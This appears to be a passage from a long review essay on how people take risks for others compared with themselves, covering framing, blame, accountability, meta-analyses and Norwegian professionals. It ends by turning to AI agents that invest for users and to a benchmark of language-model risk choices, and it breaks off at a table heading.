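certainty equivalent for the recipient = own certainty equivalent + d × (expected value − own certainty equivalent)

Here d runs from 0, when the decider reacts as if the outcome were their own, to 1, when they feel nothing. When d is 0.5, the certainty equivalents of €4.49 and €4.89 both move halfway to €6, so the decider takes more risk with the recipient's likely gain and less with the likely loss. The decider should become more cautious with unlikely gains, because the value of a 10% chance of €10 falls from €1.48 to €1.24. Mengarelli and colleagues, however, found no self–other difference at probabilities of 10% or less.

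The formula also implies that a decider who is cautious about losses should take more risk with a recipient's losses, because distance weakens whatever attitude the decider starts with. In two online experiments by Batteux and colleagues, 120 and 276 British participants chose between sure amounts and gambles of equal expected value, for themselves and for another participant. With gains, they gambled more for the other person than for themselves, by 0.35 and 0.22 standard deviations. With losses, there was no difference in either experiment, even though participants were cautious about losses and, according to the formula, should have gambled more for the other person. Batteux and colleagues accept that this counts against a general move towards risk neutrality.

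The evidence that frames matter less for others is stronger for gains than for losses. Zhang et al. note that earlier experiments by Raue et al. and Sun et al. also found that distance reduced caution over gains but made no difference with losses. The feelings account, however, predicts a change in both.

It also does not easily explain some results on gains. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), 69 students learned the odds by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes, instead of reading the probabilities. With gains, those choosing for themselves took an average of 1.69 gambles out of three, while those choosing for a stranger took 0.82. This is a large shift towards caution in a hypothetical task where the decider had nothing to lose. The difference disappeared among another 80 students who also saw the odds in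 writing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who have to guess the odds may choose safely to avoid blame.

In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson and colleagues suggest that emotions weaken when people decide for others. This also does not easily explain the shared-payoff result from Denmark. The deciders in that group stood to lose exactly as much of their own money as people choosing alone, so it is unclear why they would have been less afraid.

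Few of these experiments measured emotion, which is why Mengarelli and colleagues call their emotional explanation speculative. Mayiwar found no difference in reported arousal between professionals choosing for themselves and for others. People could also move towards expected value without any change in feeling. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* (2018) raises the possibility that people who know little about a recipient's preferences fall back on expected value because it is the easiest choice to justify. The results for friends fit this account about as well as the emotional one, because people generally know more about a friend's preferences than a stranger's.

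### What could reverse the Munich result?

The most obvious difference between these experiments and the Munich one is that the Munich deciders also had their own money at stake. If framing matters less for others because deciders are detached from the outcome, this attenuation should disappear when they share the outcome, as the fall in loss aversion did in Füllbrunn and Luhan's experiment. That would explain why the Munich team did not find attenuation, but not why deciders there became more cautious with gains, which needs another cause, such as the doubled amount of money or a sense of responsibility. Attenuation also does not always appear when the outcome affects only the other person. Zhou and colleagues' students showed a larger gap between gains and losses when choosing for strangers than when choosing for themselves.

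The results may also depend on whether the same people choose for themselves and for others. The Munich team used separate groups, but Ziegler and Tunney, Zhang and colleagues, and Batteux and colleagues had each participant make both kinds of choice, which may have led some to exaggerate the contrast. In Nottingham and Lincoln, though, the order in which students chose for themselves and for the stranger made no detectable difference. Wording is a less likely cause of the reversal, because the gap also narrowed in the Chinese studies, where the gains and losses were real.

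The experiments also covered different odds. The Munich team analysed likely and unlikely gains separately, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over chances from 20% to 50%. In that range, the 1992 formulas do not always predict caution with gains. For example, a 20% chance of ¥25 is worth about ¥5.43 under the formulas, slightly more than the sure ¥5. An average over such gambles therefore provides little evidence about whether distance weakens the whole fourfold pattern.

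The Danish experiment is the only one here that compared shared-payoff and other-only designs on choices where nobody could lose. Andersson and colleagues found practically the same number of safer choices in both groups and among people choosing alone. So with gains, their large sample showed neither the extra caution seen in Munich nor the extra boldness that Ziegler and Tunney found. One possible reason is that the Danish deciders always chose between two gambles. If distance mainly makes a sure amount less appealing, it would have had little effect on their choices. The experiment also had no choices between pure losses, so it cannot show whether sharing the outcome reverses the effect for losses.

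## Experiments on blame and accountability

Deciders may also be protecting themselves, since recipients can credit them for gains and blame them for losses. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* (2018) derives two predictions from this. A decider who gives a recipient a sure €6 instead of an even chance of €12 gets all the credit, whereas a win in the gamble is partly luck. Similarly, a decider who chooses a sure loss of €6 gets all the blame, but only part of it if a gamble goes wrong. People who want credit and fear blame should therefore show amplification, taking more sure gains and fewer sure losses for others than for themselves.

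Two studies supported only the first prediction. Participants were more cautious with other people's gains than with their own, but treated other people's losses like their own. The extra caution disappeared when both options were uncertain. If it came from a general norm of care with other people's money, participants should still have favoured the safer of two gambles, so the effect seems to depend on having a sure amount to choose. This might be why Andersson and colleagues found no extra caution over gains in their Danish study, where deciders always chose between two gambles.

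In Munich, too, deciders were more cautious with likely gains when a recipient shared the outcome. With losses they took slightly more risk, as the blame explanation predicts, but that shift was not statistically significant. Such weak results for losses are hard to reconcile with the explanation, because people presumably fear blame most when they lose someone else's money. Perhaps deciders care more about getting credit than avoiding blame, or expect recipients to resent a failed gamble as much as a sure loss.

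### Does gambling deflect blame?

Tykocinski, Amir and Ayal (2017), in *Embracing Chance Tactically*, use the same reasoning to explain the framing effect itself. They suggest that people gamble over losses to distance themselves from a bad outcome, and take sure gains to associate themselves with a good one. In four studies, they varied how much responsibility participants had for the outcome. Participants with high responsibility gambled more in loss frames than in gain frames, as people usually do. The framing effect disappeared among participants whose role or circumstances gave them little responsibility.

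This could help reconcile amplification with attenuation. Deciders who feel very responsible for a recipient would show a strong gain–loss pattern, while those choosing anonymously for a stranger would show a weak one. But people with little responsibility probably also care less about the outcome, so the risk-as-feelings explanation predicts the same pattern. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying who sees the choice while keeping the decider's own stake the same.

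It is also unclear whether gambling protects a decider from blame. *Better Safe than Sorry* distinguishes being responsible for an outcome from acting responsibly, and points out that people can still hold a decider responsible for choosing to take a risk. For example, a patient's family might accept that an operation failed through bad luck and still blame the surgeon for attempting it. The Munich recipients gave higher ratings for sure losses than for gambles over losses, which also suggests that gambling offered deciders little protection.

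Observers may instead blame people for choosing differently than they would have themselves. *Moral judgments of risky choices* (2017) predicts that blame and praise will show a framing effect for this reason. A 2022 article by Dorison and Heller, on the reading list in the Alliance for Decision Education's *The Science of Changing Course*, is titled *Observers Penalize Decision Makers Whose Risk Preferences Are Unaffected By Loss-Gain Framing*. If the finding matches the title, a decider who sensibly ignores the wording may get more blame than one who follows it.

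### Choosing what most people would choose

Experimenters at Maastricht University tested another version of the blame explanation. They assumed that people blame others for choices they would not have made themselves, so deciders who want to avoid blame should move towards what most recipients would choose. Cautious deciders should take more risk for others, and bold deciders should take less. These changes can cancel out, so group averages could show no self–other difference even if nearly everyone chose differently for others than for themselves.

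The analysis covered 102 participants in a shared-payoff experiment. Each completed four sets of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. One set was for themselves alone, one for themselves and one recipient, and one for themselves and three recipients. In the remaining set, two participants agreed on their choices by online chat, and the outcome went to both of them and three recipients. The average number of safe choices hardly differed between the four conditions. Adding one recipient had no reliable effect, but when the number rose from one to three, cautious participants took more risk and bold participants took less, which brought their choices closer to what most people preferred. The joint choices moved closer still.

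Some of the movement towards the majority may have happened anyway, because people who make unusually cautious choices in one task tend to be closer to average in the next. The experimenters estimated this drift from 54 people who did all four tasks for themselves, but their method understates it by a quarter because it compares each task with the person's average over all four, including the task itself. Suppose someone makes eight safe choices in one task and four in each of the others. The actual fall is four, but the person's average is five, so the estimate records a fall of only three.

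The experimenters also found no significant difference between choosing alone and choosing for three recipients, although that comparison should show the largest effect of individual responsibility. The joint choices may reflect ordinary compromise, since for 81% of pairs the number of safe choices fell between the two partners' own numbers. Participants who had already made joint choices were later somewhat better at matching the majority on their own, which supports the blame explanation. Overall, this is weak evidence for the plausible idea that cautious and bold deciders move in opposite directions.

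### Deciders who have to explain themselves

If fear of blame affects choices, holding deciders accountable should strengthen that effect. Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, found that people were less loss averse when they expected to justify their decisions to someone else. He attributes this to greater mental effort. Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2012), in *Risk-taking for others under accountability*, found the same reduction in a shared-payoff design when deciders had to justify their choices.

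Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann (2014), in *Risk taking by agents*, report that recipients in the 2012 experiment could question the decider in person afterwards. This accountability made deciders more willing to accept gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss, but did not change their choices when only gains or only losses were possible. Having to justify their choices therefore seems to have reduced deciders' loss aversion without changing the gain–loss pattern. Pollmann and colleagues suggest that loss aversion may be difficult to justify. A decider might struggle to explain turning down an even chance of winning €8 or losing €5.

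Pollmann and colleagues tested a different kind of accountability, in which recipients could reward the decider with money. Each decider split 100 points, worth €1, between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset had a one-third chance of gaining 250% and a two-thirds chance of losing the whole amount invested, so its expected return was 16.7%. Some participants invested for themselves, and others invested a recipient's points with no stake of their own. In two further groups, the recipient could pay the decider up to 100 points, either before or after learning the outcome.

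In the first round, people put about 54 points into the risky asset when investing for themselves and about 70 when investing for a recipient who could not reward them. They invested about 50 when the recipient would decide on the reward before learning the outcome, and about 57 when the recipient would decide afterwards. Accountability therefore reduced investment for others to roughly the level people chose for themselves. But by the fifth round, three of the groups invested similar amounts, and only those whose recipients decided on the reward before learning the outcome still invested less.

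These results could reflect a wish to earn the reward as much as a fear of blame. They also depend on small details of the experiment. An earlier experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy used a similar task and found more caution with other people's money, not less. Pollmann and colleagues speculate that the instructions made the difference, because Eriksen and Kvaløy called the recipient "your client" and told deciders to manage that person's money, while Pollmann and colleagues referred only to another participant.

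Lukas, Neubert and Schöndube (2024), in *Exploring decision-making*, studied a situation closer to that of a manager working for a firm. They put students in Hannover into 180 pairs, each with an agent and a principal. The agent chose between two projects and received part of the profit, and the principal received the rest. The riskier project had a higher expected return for both, but only the principal could lose money. In some groups, agents had to explain themselves to the principal in a computer chat, either after every choice or only after bad results.

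Agents who had to justify themselves chose the riskier project less often, even when the principal privately preferred it. The opposite happened in the 2012 experiment, perhaps because the decider there shared any loss with the recipient, whereas an agent in Hannover would have had to explain a loss that fell entirely on someone else. The difference is significant in a simple test that treats an agent's repeated choices as separate observations, but narrowly misses significance in a model that accounts for the repetition.

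Communication had a clearer effect. When agents did not have to justify their choice, they chose the riskier project about 58% of the time if they did not know what the principal wanted, and about 95% of the time if the principal had recommended it. Having to justify the choice made agents somewhat less likely to follow the recommendation, but they still chose the riskier project much more often than agents without a recommendation.

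### Accountability after a gain or a loss

*Third-party decision-making under risk as a function of prior gains and losses* (Losecaat Vermeer, Boksem and Sanfey, 2020) tested whether accountability changes the gap between gains and losses, which the experiments above did not. The participants were 115 female students. On each trial, a student tried to press a button exactly one second after a signal. She won €1.20 if her timing was good enough and lost €1.20 if it was not. She could then accept or refuse a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing between €1 and €1.40.

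One group of students played for themselves, and two groups played for an anonymous recipient. One of these two groups expected the recipient to rate only the final amount of money, while the other expected the recipient to see and rate their choices as well. A good rating earned the decider €1.

| Who got the money | What the recipient would rate | Gambled after a gain | Gambled after a loss | Gap |
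|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | – | 35% | 56% | 21 points |
| Recipient | Choices and final amount | 43% | 57% | 14 points |
| Recipient | Final amount only | 49% | 57% | 8 points |

Earlier gains and losses therefore influenced choices for others less than choices for oneself, and the influence was weakest when the recipient would not see the choices. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gambled overall, so there was no general shift towards caution or boldness. The gap between gambling after gains and gambling after losses changed almost entirely because of choices after gains, but the groups did not differ significantly in those choices alone.

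Accountability appears to partly restore the weakened gain–loss pattern here, as one would expect if the pattern depends on how responsible people feel. Losecaat Vermeer and colleagues suggest instead that deciders pay more attention to each gain and loss when someone will examine their choices. They also suggest that deciders may have gambled after losses to make up for their own bad timing, which had just cost the recipient money. That motive would not arise in most framing studies, where the decider has not caused the loss. The gambles were also the same after gains and losses, so the result concerns how recent events affect risk-taking rather than how people choose between a sure loss and a gamble.

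Demnitz (2020), in *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others*, tested accountability in a task where participants could only lose money. They used weather forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. They were less cautious when choosing for an unknown participant than for themselves, and having to justify their decisions made those choosing for a stranger even less cautious. This fits the idea that people gamble over losses to deflect blame, since they could blame a loss on the weather. But in a separate task about choosing crops to make money, the results supported none of Demnitz's hypotheses about choosing for others.

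### When caution costs the recipient money

Some choices that look cautious may not be meant to protect anyone. In *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019) asked participants at the University of Warwick to learn about decks of cards by drawing from them. Every deck paid money, but the decks differed in their average payout and in how much their payouts varied. Participants then chose one deck for themselves and one for another participant.

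When two decks had the same average payout, people took about as much risk for the other person as for themselves. When the more variable deck also paid £2 more on average, they chose the safer deck more often for the other person, by 35 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second.

Olschewski and colleagues also included choices between two equally variable decks, one of which paid more. In the first experiment, 26 of the 58 participants gave the other person the worse deck at least five times out of six. In choices where the riskier deck paid more, this antisocial group chose the safer deck 61 percentage points more often for the other person than for themselves. Among the 25 prosocial participants, who consistently gave the other person the better deck, the difference was 7 points and not significant. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance for the second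 experiment, in which 13 of 67 participants were antisocial. The difference was 70 points in that group and 5 points among the prosocial participants.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because participants nearly always chose the better deck for themselves. Olschewski and colleagues think uncertainty makes it easier to treat someone badly, since the bad outcome might never happen. But uncertainty can't be the full explanation, because 17 of the 67 participants in the second experiment gave the other person a certain £4 when they could have given a certain £6 at no cost to themselves.

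Antisocial motives probably do not explain the results of most other experiments on self–other differences. Many used options with equal expected value, so a decider could not lower the recipient's average payout by choosing the safer one. In Munich, a decider who gave the recipient less would also have earned less. But when the risky option pays more on average, caution and ill will can lead to the same choice, so researchers need a separate test to tell them apart.

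### Who gets the blame for an AI agent's choices?

An AI agent that invests a user's savings has no career or reputation of its own to protect, but the company that made it has a reputation to protect. Users may complain or stop using the product, and courts may hold the company liable. Blame could therefore affect how much risk the company decides the agent should take, even if the agent itself has no wish to avoid blame.

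A company might respond as the agents in Hannover did and make its product more cautious than users want. Users notice when they lose money, but they may never learn of a profitable gamble the agent turned down. The company might also want the agent to follow the usual gain–loss pattern if users dislike decision makers who ignore the wording. None of these experiments involved companies designing AI agents, so they cannot show which pressure would be stronger.

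The Hannover results suggest that it helps to ask users how much risk they want before the agent acts. The agent would then have a better idea of what to choose, and the company could point to the user's instructions if the choice turned out badly. The timing of users' judgments also matters. Pollmann and colleagues cite earlier research by Baron and Hershey in which people rated decision makers as more competent after a lucky outcome, even though the outcome was not evidence of the decision's quality. A company that adjusts its agent according to users' ratings could therefore reward good luck, unless users rate the choices before they know the results.

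## What the pooled studies and a 2025 test on professionals show

Most experiments on self–other differences are small, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis averages many studies, so chance errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Batteux and colleagues pooled 49 studies, with 7,576 participants in total, that compared the risks people took for themselves with the risks they took for another person or a group. Of the 78 effect sizes they calculated, 27 came from unpublished work.

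### How choices become a single number

Some studies count how often people gamble, while others record how much they invest. To compare them, the team divided the difference between choices for a recipient and choices for oneself by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' choices vary. The result, after a small correction for sample size, is called Hedges' g. It is positive when people took more risk for the recipient than for themselves and negative when they took less. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

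Studies that report only percentages need an extra step. Suppose 40% of people gamble for themselves and 50% gamble for a recipient. The odds of gambling rise from 40:60 to 50:50, which is a ratio of 1.5. The usual conversion is then

g ≈ ln(1.5) × √3/π ≈ 0.22

Across all 49 studies, g was 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.092 to 0.109. People therefore show no general tendency to take more or less risk for others than for themselves. But the results for particular kinds of choice suggest that opposite effects cancelled out in this average.

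| Kind of choice | Effect sizes | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, all choices | 54 | 0.010 | −0.099 to 0.120 |
| Money, gains only | 24 | 0.163 | −0.003 to 0.328 |
| Money, losses only | 12 | −0.264 | −0.507 to −0.022 |
| Money, gains with a possible loss | 18 | −0.020 | −0.202 to 0.162 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.267 | −0.430 to −0.105 |
| Personal relationships | 9 | 0.554 | 0.285 to 0.823 |

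### Attenuation in choices about money

With money, people took somewhat more risk for others than for themselves over gains and less over losses, a pattern called attenuation. Suppose people choosing for themselves gamble 40% of the time with gains and 60% of the time with losses. The pooled estimates imply that they would gamble about 47% of the time with a recipient's gains and 48% with a recipient's losses, so the gap between gains and losses would almost disappear. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough to include anything from almost no change in the gap to a reversal of it.

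The result for gains narrowly misses significance (p = .054), and the result for losses is significant (p = .033) but comes from only 12 effect sizes. The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two, which is what attenuation refers to. Batteux and colleagues found that the effect of choosing for others was 0.45 lower with losses than with gains (p = .004), in a regression that also controlled for recipient type, study design, whether the outcomes were real and whether the study was published.

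That regression as a whole was not significant (p = .179), mainly because the other variables explained very little. The team had used the risk-as-feelings hypothesis to predict the difference between gains and losses, so the weak overall result is a less serious objection than it would be if they had searched through many variables and picked the one that worked.

The margins of error are a bigger worry. The 54 effect sizes for money came from only 31 studies, but the comparisons between frames treat them all as separate evidence, which can make the results look too precise. The 31 studies also agree more closely than expected. If they differed only by chance, the standard measure of their spread would be about 30, but it is 11.4, so the individual studies' margins of error may be too large. The first problem could make the p-values too small and the second could make them too large, so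 it makes little sense to treat p = .033 as a finding and p = .054 as a failure.

Batteux and colleagues found little sign of publication bias in the financial studies, but their checks used one average per study. If journals favoured studies that found attenuation, the published effects would be too high for gains and too low for losses, and averaging the two might hide the bias.

For gambles that mix gains with a possible loss, the average difference between choosing for others and choosing for oneself is almost exactly zero. If people were less loss averse for others, they should accept more of these gambles for them. This doesn't refute the experiments that measured loss aversion more directly, because many of the pooled choices were investment tasks, in which other things also affect how much people risk. But it suggests that lower loss aversion makes little difference to risk-taking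 across the range of tasks researchers have used.

The meta-analysis does not outweigh the signs of amplification in the Munich experiments either. It may not include them, since the main text does not list the pooled studies and the Munich experiments are not among the 11 studies the introduction cites as evidence that financial results conflict. Even if they are included, the average does not separate designs where the chooser shares the payoff from those where only the other person receives it.

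### Do larger sums make people more careful?

All but one of the financial studies involved two- or three-digit amounts, and any real payments were usually even smaller. People might be more careful with a recipient's life savings. Batteux and colleagues expected this when they designed their two later experiments with British participants.

In one experiment, half the participants made hypothetical choices about amounts of up to £100, and the other half about amounts of up to £1 million. The size of the amounts did not reliably affect the difference between choices for others and choices for oneself. The other experiment paid a bonus that depended on some of the choices. Participants who saw amounts of up to £50 took 0.25 standard deviations more risk for others than for themselves, while those who saw amounts of up to £10 showed no difference.

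So larger sums did not produce the expected caution, and may even have led people to take more risks. But £50 would have counted as a small amount in the hypothetical experiment, and nobody's bonus could exceed £15, so we can infer little from the results about how people would treat a real recipient's savings.

### Two other meta-analyses

An earlier meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov reached a different conclusion. It pooled 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). It found that people were slightly more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations overall. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations when losses were possible and close to zero when only gains were at stake.

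Batteux and colleagues see their results as consistent with this because, when they combined all kinds of decision, they too found more caution for others with losses but not with gains. However, their combined figures for losses mix frame with subject matter. All 12 effect sizes for pure losses came from choices about money, and all seven for losses with a possible gain came from medical choices. The combined result therefore adds nothing to the separate results for money and medicine. For attenuation, the most important difference is over gains, where Atanasov found no shift and Batteux and colleagues found a small, uncertain one.

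Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found a small average shift towards taking more risk for others. Mayiwar reports it as 0.10 standard deviations, just inside the confidence interval for Batteux and colleagues' overall estimate, so the two meta-analyses do not really conflict. The average does not measure attenuation, and it hides large differences between studies. In high-stakes hypothetical scenarios like the ones Mayiwar later used, Polman and Wu found effects between −0.66 and −0.78.

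### Why are people cautious with health and bold with romance?

The results differ more between medical, personal and financial choices than between gains and losses. People were more cautious for others in medical decisions and bolder in decisions about relationships, a pattern that neither amplification nor attenuation predicts.

Stone and Allgaier proposed social values theory as an explanation in 2008. According to the theory, people choosing for themselves weigh many considerations, such as effort, embarrassment and how much they want the outcome. When they choose for someone else, they mostly follow a norm about what a person ought to do in that situation, so they take more risk for the recipient if other people admire risk-taking and less if other people admire caution.

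Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, tested both halves of this prediction. They first asked 309 American students what they would do in various situations and what their ideal selves would do. The students said their ideal selves would take fewer risks than they would when physical safety was involved, but more in romantic situations. They also said how much their social group would approve of each choice, and these answers followed the same pattern.

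The researchers then selected eight safety scenarios and four romantic ones in which these values were clear, and gave them to 270 other students. The students either chose for themselves, chose for a named friend or predicted what the friend would choose.

| Scenarios | Took the risk for themselves | Took the risk for a friend | Predicted that the friend would take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 31% | 18% | 32% |
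| Romantic relationships | 55% | 77% | 53% |

For example, 49% would have kept their own seat next to a passenger with flu, but only 16% would have left a friend there. While 58% would have asked an attractive person to dance, 91% would have had their friend ask.

The students expected their friends to behave much as they would themselves, and then chose differently for them, which shows that they were not trying to copy their friends. A second experiment with 312 students used scenarios involving bird flu, a radioactive bomb and hand washing. Students chose more caution for a friend than for themselves, although a separate group predicted that friends would be less cautious than they themselves would be.

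The results are also difficult to explain only by people having weaker feelings when they choose for someone else. Fear of rejection could make people too timid in their own love lives, and they would feel less of it when choosing for a friend. But they would also feel less fear of injury, which should make them less careful with a friend's safety than with their own, and they were more careful with the friend's.

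Social values theory is a limited explanation of the pooled results. Stone and colleagues deliberately picked scenarios with strong social values, so their experiments show that such values can matter, but not how often they do. All the relationship studies in the meta-analysis used or adapted the same set of scenarios, which may be why they agree so well. Their large average effect may not apply to other personal decisions, such as whether a friend should move abroad or end a marriage.

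In medicine, the cautious choice is not always obvious. Batteux and colleagues note that people are more likely to choose a treatment for someone else if it helps avoid a painful or deadly illness, but also more likely to refuse one that carries a risk of death. Deciders might be following a norm that puts survival first, and doctors may also fear being sued. The meta-analysis does not separate these motives.

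It also does not show that people are more careful with the health of those close to them than with a stranger's, although Batteux and colleagues say so. The average effect was −0.260 for close recipients and −0.319 for strangers, so any difference goes the other way. The mistake seems to come from the test, because the published figures match a test of whether the two averages differ from zero, not whether they differ from each other. The regression for money does not have this problem because it compares gains and losses directly.

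With money, social values theory explains the near-zero average difference better than it explains attenuation. Stone and Allgaier found that people did not particularly admire risk-taking in money decisions, which fits that average. The theory would also explain attenuation only if people admired boldness with gains and caution with losses. Researchers could measure this as Stone and colleagues did, but Batteux and colleagues say it is still unclear which social values apply to financial decisions.

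### Four experiments with Norwegian professionals

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and other people with no special experience of choosing for others. Mayiwar instead recruited 1,337 people in Norway, mostly through their employers, for four experiments. Each experiment was preregistered, meaning its hypotheses and planned analysis were recorded in advance.

Participants read a version of the Disease Problem rewritten for working life. Financial advisers at a trade union chose between pension investments, either for themselves or for a client. Leaders in local government and staff at a hospital, most of them leaders, considered possible redundancies, and a general sample of employees and leaders considered a salary negotiation. In these three experiments, the other person was a colleague rather than a client. Everyone saw both the gain and loss frames, in random order, and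 rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

| Participants | Number | Gain frame | Loss frame | Choosing for themselves | Choosing for another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 271 | 3.16 | 3.48 | 3.45 | 3.19 |
| Local government leaders | 237 | 4.30 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Hospital staff | 239 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 4.28 | 4.27 |
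| General sample | 590 | 3.28 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.42 |

The framing effect was significant in all four experiments but small, between 0.3 and 0.4 points, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The averages stayed below the midpoint of 5 in both frames, so these professionals, like the people choosing for themselves in Munich, were less cautious with losses but not risk seeking. Participants saw both versions one after the other, which may have kept the effect small because they could notice the similarity and try to be consistent.

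The self–other difference was not significant in any experiment. The largest was among the financial advisers, who were 0.26 points more cautious for clients (p = .204). When Mayiwar looked only at which option they picked, not how strongly they preferred it, the advisers' extra caution was significant (p = .009), but this analysis was exploratory and the other three groups showed nothing similar. Mayiwar suggests that advisers' training may explain their caution, because Norway has had a certification scheme for them since 2009. A 1990 study by Roszkowski and Snelbecker also found financial professionals more conservative with clients' money than with their own.

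### Did the professionals rule out attenuation?

Each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a framing effect that fully reversed when people chose for others, provided the reversal was large enough. Mayiwar acknowledges that none had enough participants to detect attenuation, where the framing effect becomes weaker but doesn't reverse. A non-significant result in any single experiment is therefore poor evidence against attenuation.

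Based on the published correlations, the framing effect was larger when people chose for others than when they chose for themselves, by roughly 0.5 points among the advisers and 0.2 points among both the local government leaders and the hospital staff. In the general sample, the difference was close to zero. When the four experiments are pooled, with more weight on the more precise ones, the framing effect is on average about 0.13 points larger for others, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.33.

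If choosing for others had halved the framing effect, the figure would have been around −0.15, which is outside that range. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded figures, and it assumes that four different scenarios measure the same thing. It is still evidence against a large reduction in the framing effect among these professionals. The difference is slightly in the direction of a larger effect, but it is also compatible with no change.

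Mayiwar instead relies on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured no change in the framing effect by between 25 to 1 and 97 to 1. Such ratios depend on the effect size assumed in the analysis, which was fairly large here. By the same method, the data from the first three experiments slightly favoured no framing effect, even though the standard tests found one each time. The method seems insensitive to effects of the size that matter here, so the high ratios are weaker evidence than they look.

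The experiments also tested the idea that people feel less and think more when they choose for others. Participants reported how much they relied on intuition, how carefully they analysed the options and how emotionally aroused they felt. Careful analysis did not differ significantly between choices for oneself and for others in any experiment. The advisers relied less on intuition for clients than for themselves (5.01 against 5.74 on a nine-point scale), and the local government leaders felt less aroused when choosing for a colleague (3.82 against 4.59). Neither result appeared in the other groups, but when Mayiwar combined all four experiments, arousal was slightly lower in choices for others.

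If the feelings explanation of attenuation is right, the framing effect should shrink when people feel calmer. The local government leaders felt calmer when choosing for a colleague, but their framing effect did not shrink. Either the drop in arousal was too small to matter, or this kind of framing effect does not depend much on arousal. Participants rated their feelings only after answering both versions of the problem, so the ratings cannot show whether the loss frame was more upsetting.

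Mayiwar's results contradict the pooled results for money less directly than they might seem to. Many of the pooled studies compared real or imagined wins with losses, whereas Mayiwar changed only the wording. Two of the four scenarios were about redundancies, which resemble public policy more than a bet. An earlier study by Raue and co-authors did find a change in framing effects among doctors and hotel managers, but it changed the recipient and also made the situation more distant in time and place, any of which could have caused the change.

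### When the two versions leave out different facts

Experiments that change only the wording can also leave out different information in each version. In the Disease Problem, the gain frame says only how many people the sure option will save, and the loss frame says only how many will die, while both describe the gamble in full. People may therefore choose differently because of the missing information rather than because one version is about gains and the other about losses.

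DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this systematically. As Dou, in *Risky Choice Framing Effect is Partially a Result of Mismatched Options*, explains, a description of the sure option can include the good outcome, the bad outcome or both, and so can a description of the gamble. That makes nine possible pairs of descriptions in each frame, and 9 × 9 = 81 ways to compare a gain version with a loss version. A review of earlier experiments by Broniatowski and Reyna had covered only seven of these, according to Dou and DeKay (2019), in *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*

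The sure option in the Disease Problem shows how much room there is for manipulation.

| What the description includes | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome only | 200 people will be saved | 200 people will not die |
| Bad outcome only | 400 people will not be saved | 400 people will die |
| Both | 200 will be saved and 400 will not | 400 will die and 200 will not |

The classic experiment compares the top left cell with the middle right one. Comparing "400 people will not be saved" with "200 people will not die" instead would make the sure option sound worse in the gain frame than in the loss frame. The usual framing effect could then shrink or reverse, although the outcomes would be the same.

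DeKay and Dou ran the 81 comparisons with 906 people online and 521 students. The framing effect could grow, disappear or reverse depending on the descriptions. Much of this variation depended on whether a description sounded good or bad, or on its gist, the simple point people take from it, such as "some people will be saved". Prospect theory does not predict this variation, because the numbers of lives and the probabilities stay the same. But a considerable framing effect remained when DeKay and Dou balanced the descriptions across the two frames.

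The effect remained when every option had a complete description, although earlier work had suggested that it would vanish. Only 97 participants had seen complete descriptions, so the result needed checking. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions, and found the effect again. Incomplete descriptions therefore exaggerate or distort framing effects, but they do not create all of them.

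This complicates the evidence that wording matters less when people choose for others. In Ziegler and Tunney's keep-or-lose task, each version stated only the amount kept or only the amount lost. The wording may have affected choices for a stranger less because a stranger's losses bothered participants less. Participants may also have taken more care to work out the missing amount when the money belonged to someone else. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving deciders complete descriptions, such as "keep £100 and lose £50", and checking whether the framing effect is still smaller when they choose for someone else.

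## Language models choosing for themselves, for a person and for another AI

Most AI agents run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. A model could pick up people's habits with risk from that writing, including how they treat other people's risks, or it could simply calculate, whoever the recipient is. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, having each one choose for itself, for a person and for another AI. Their paper, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, reports models of both kinds. Hayley Clatterbuck, one of the team, also co-wrote the paper about Nate and Kate's restaurant.

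### A ladder of sure amounts

The payoffs in this test are tokens with no value outside the game. The model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which has an expected value of 10. The researchers raise the sure amount one token at a time. In the basic version, it runs from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each of the eleven choices 50 times. The researchers then fit a curve to the share of sure choices at each step. The model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which this curve crosses 50%.

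A risk neutral model usually scores about 9.5 on this ladder rather than 10. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At exactly 10 the two options have equal expected value, and most models take the sure tokens, so the switch falls between 9 and 10 and the fitted curve puts it in the middle. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) found the same tendency in a separate test, where most models gambled only 11% to 38% of the time when the options had equal expected value. A slightly cautious model that valued the gamble at 9.2 tokens would give the same answers, so a score of 9.5 does not prove exact risk neutrality.

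### Which models were more cautious for a person?

The table gives certainty equivalents in tokens. Lower figures mean more caution.

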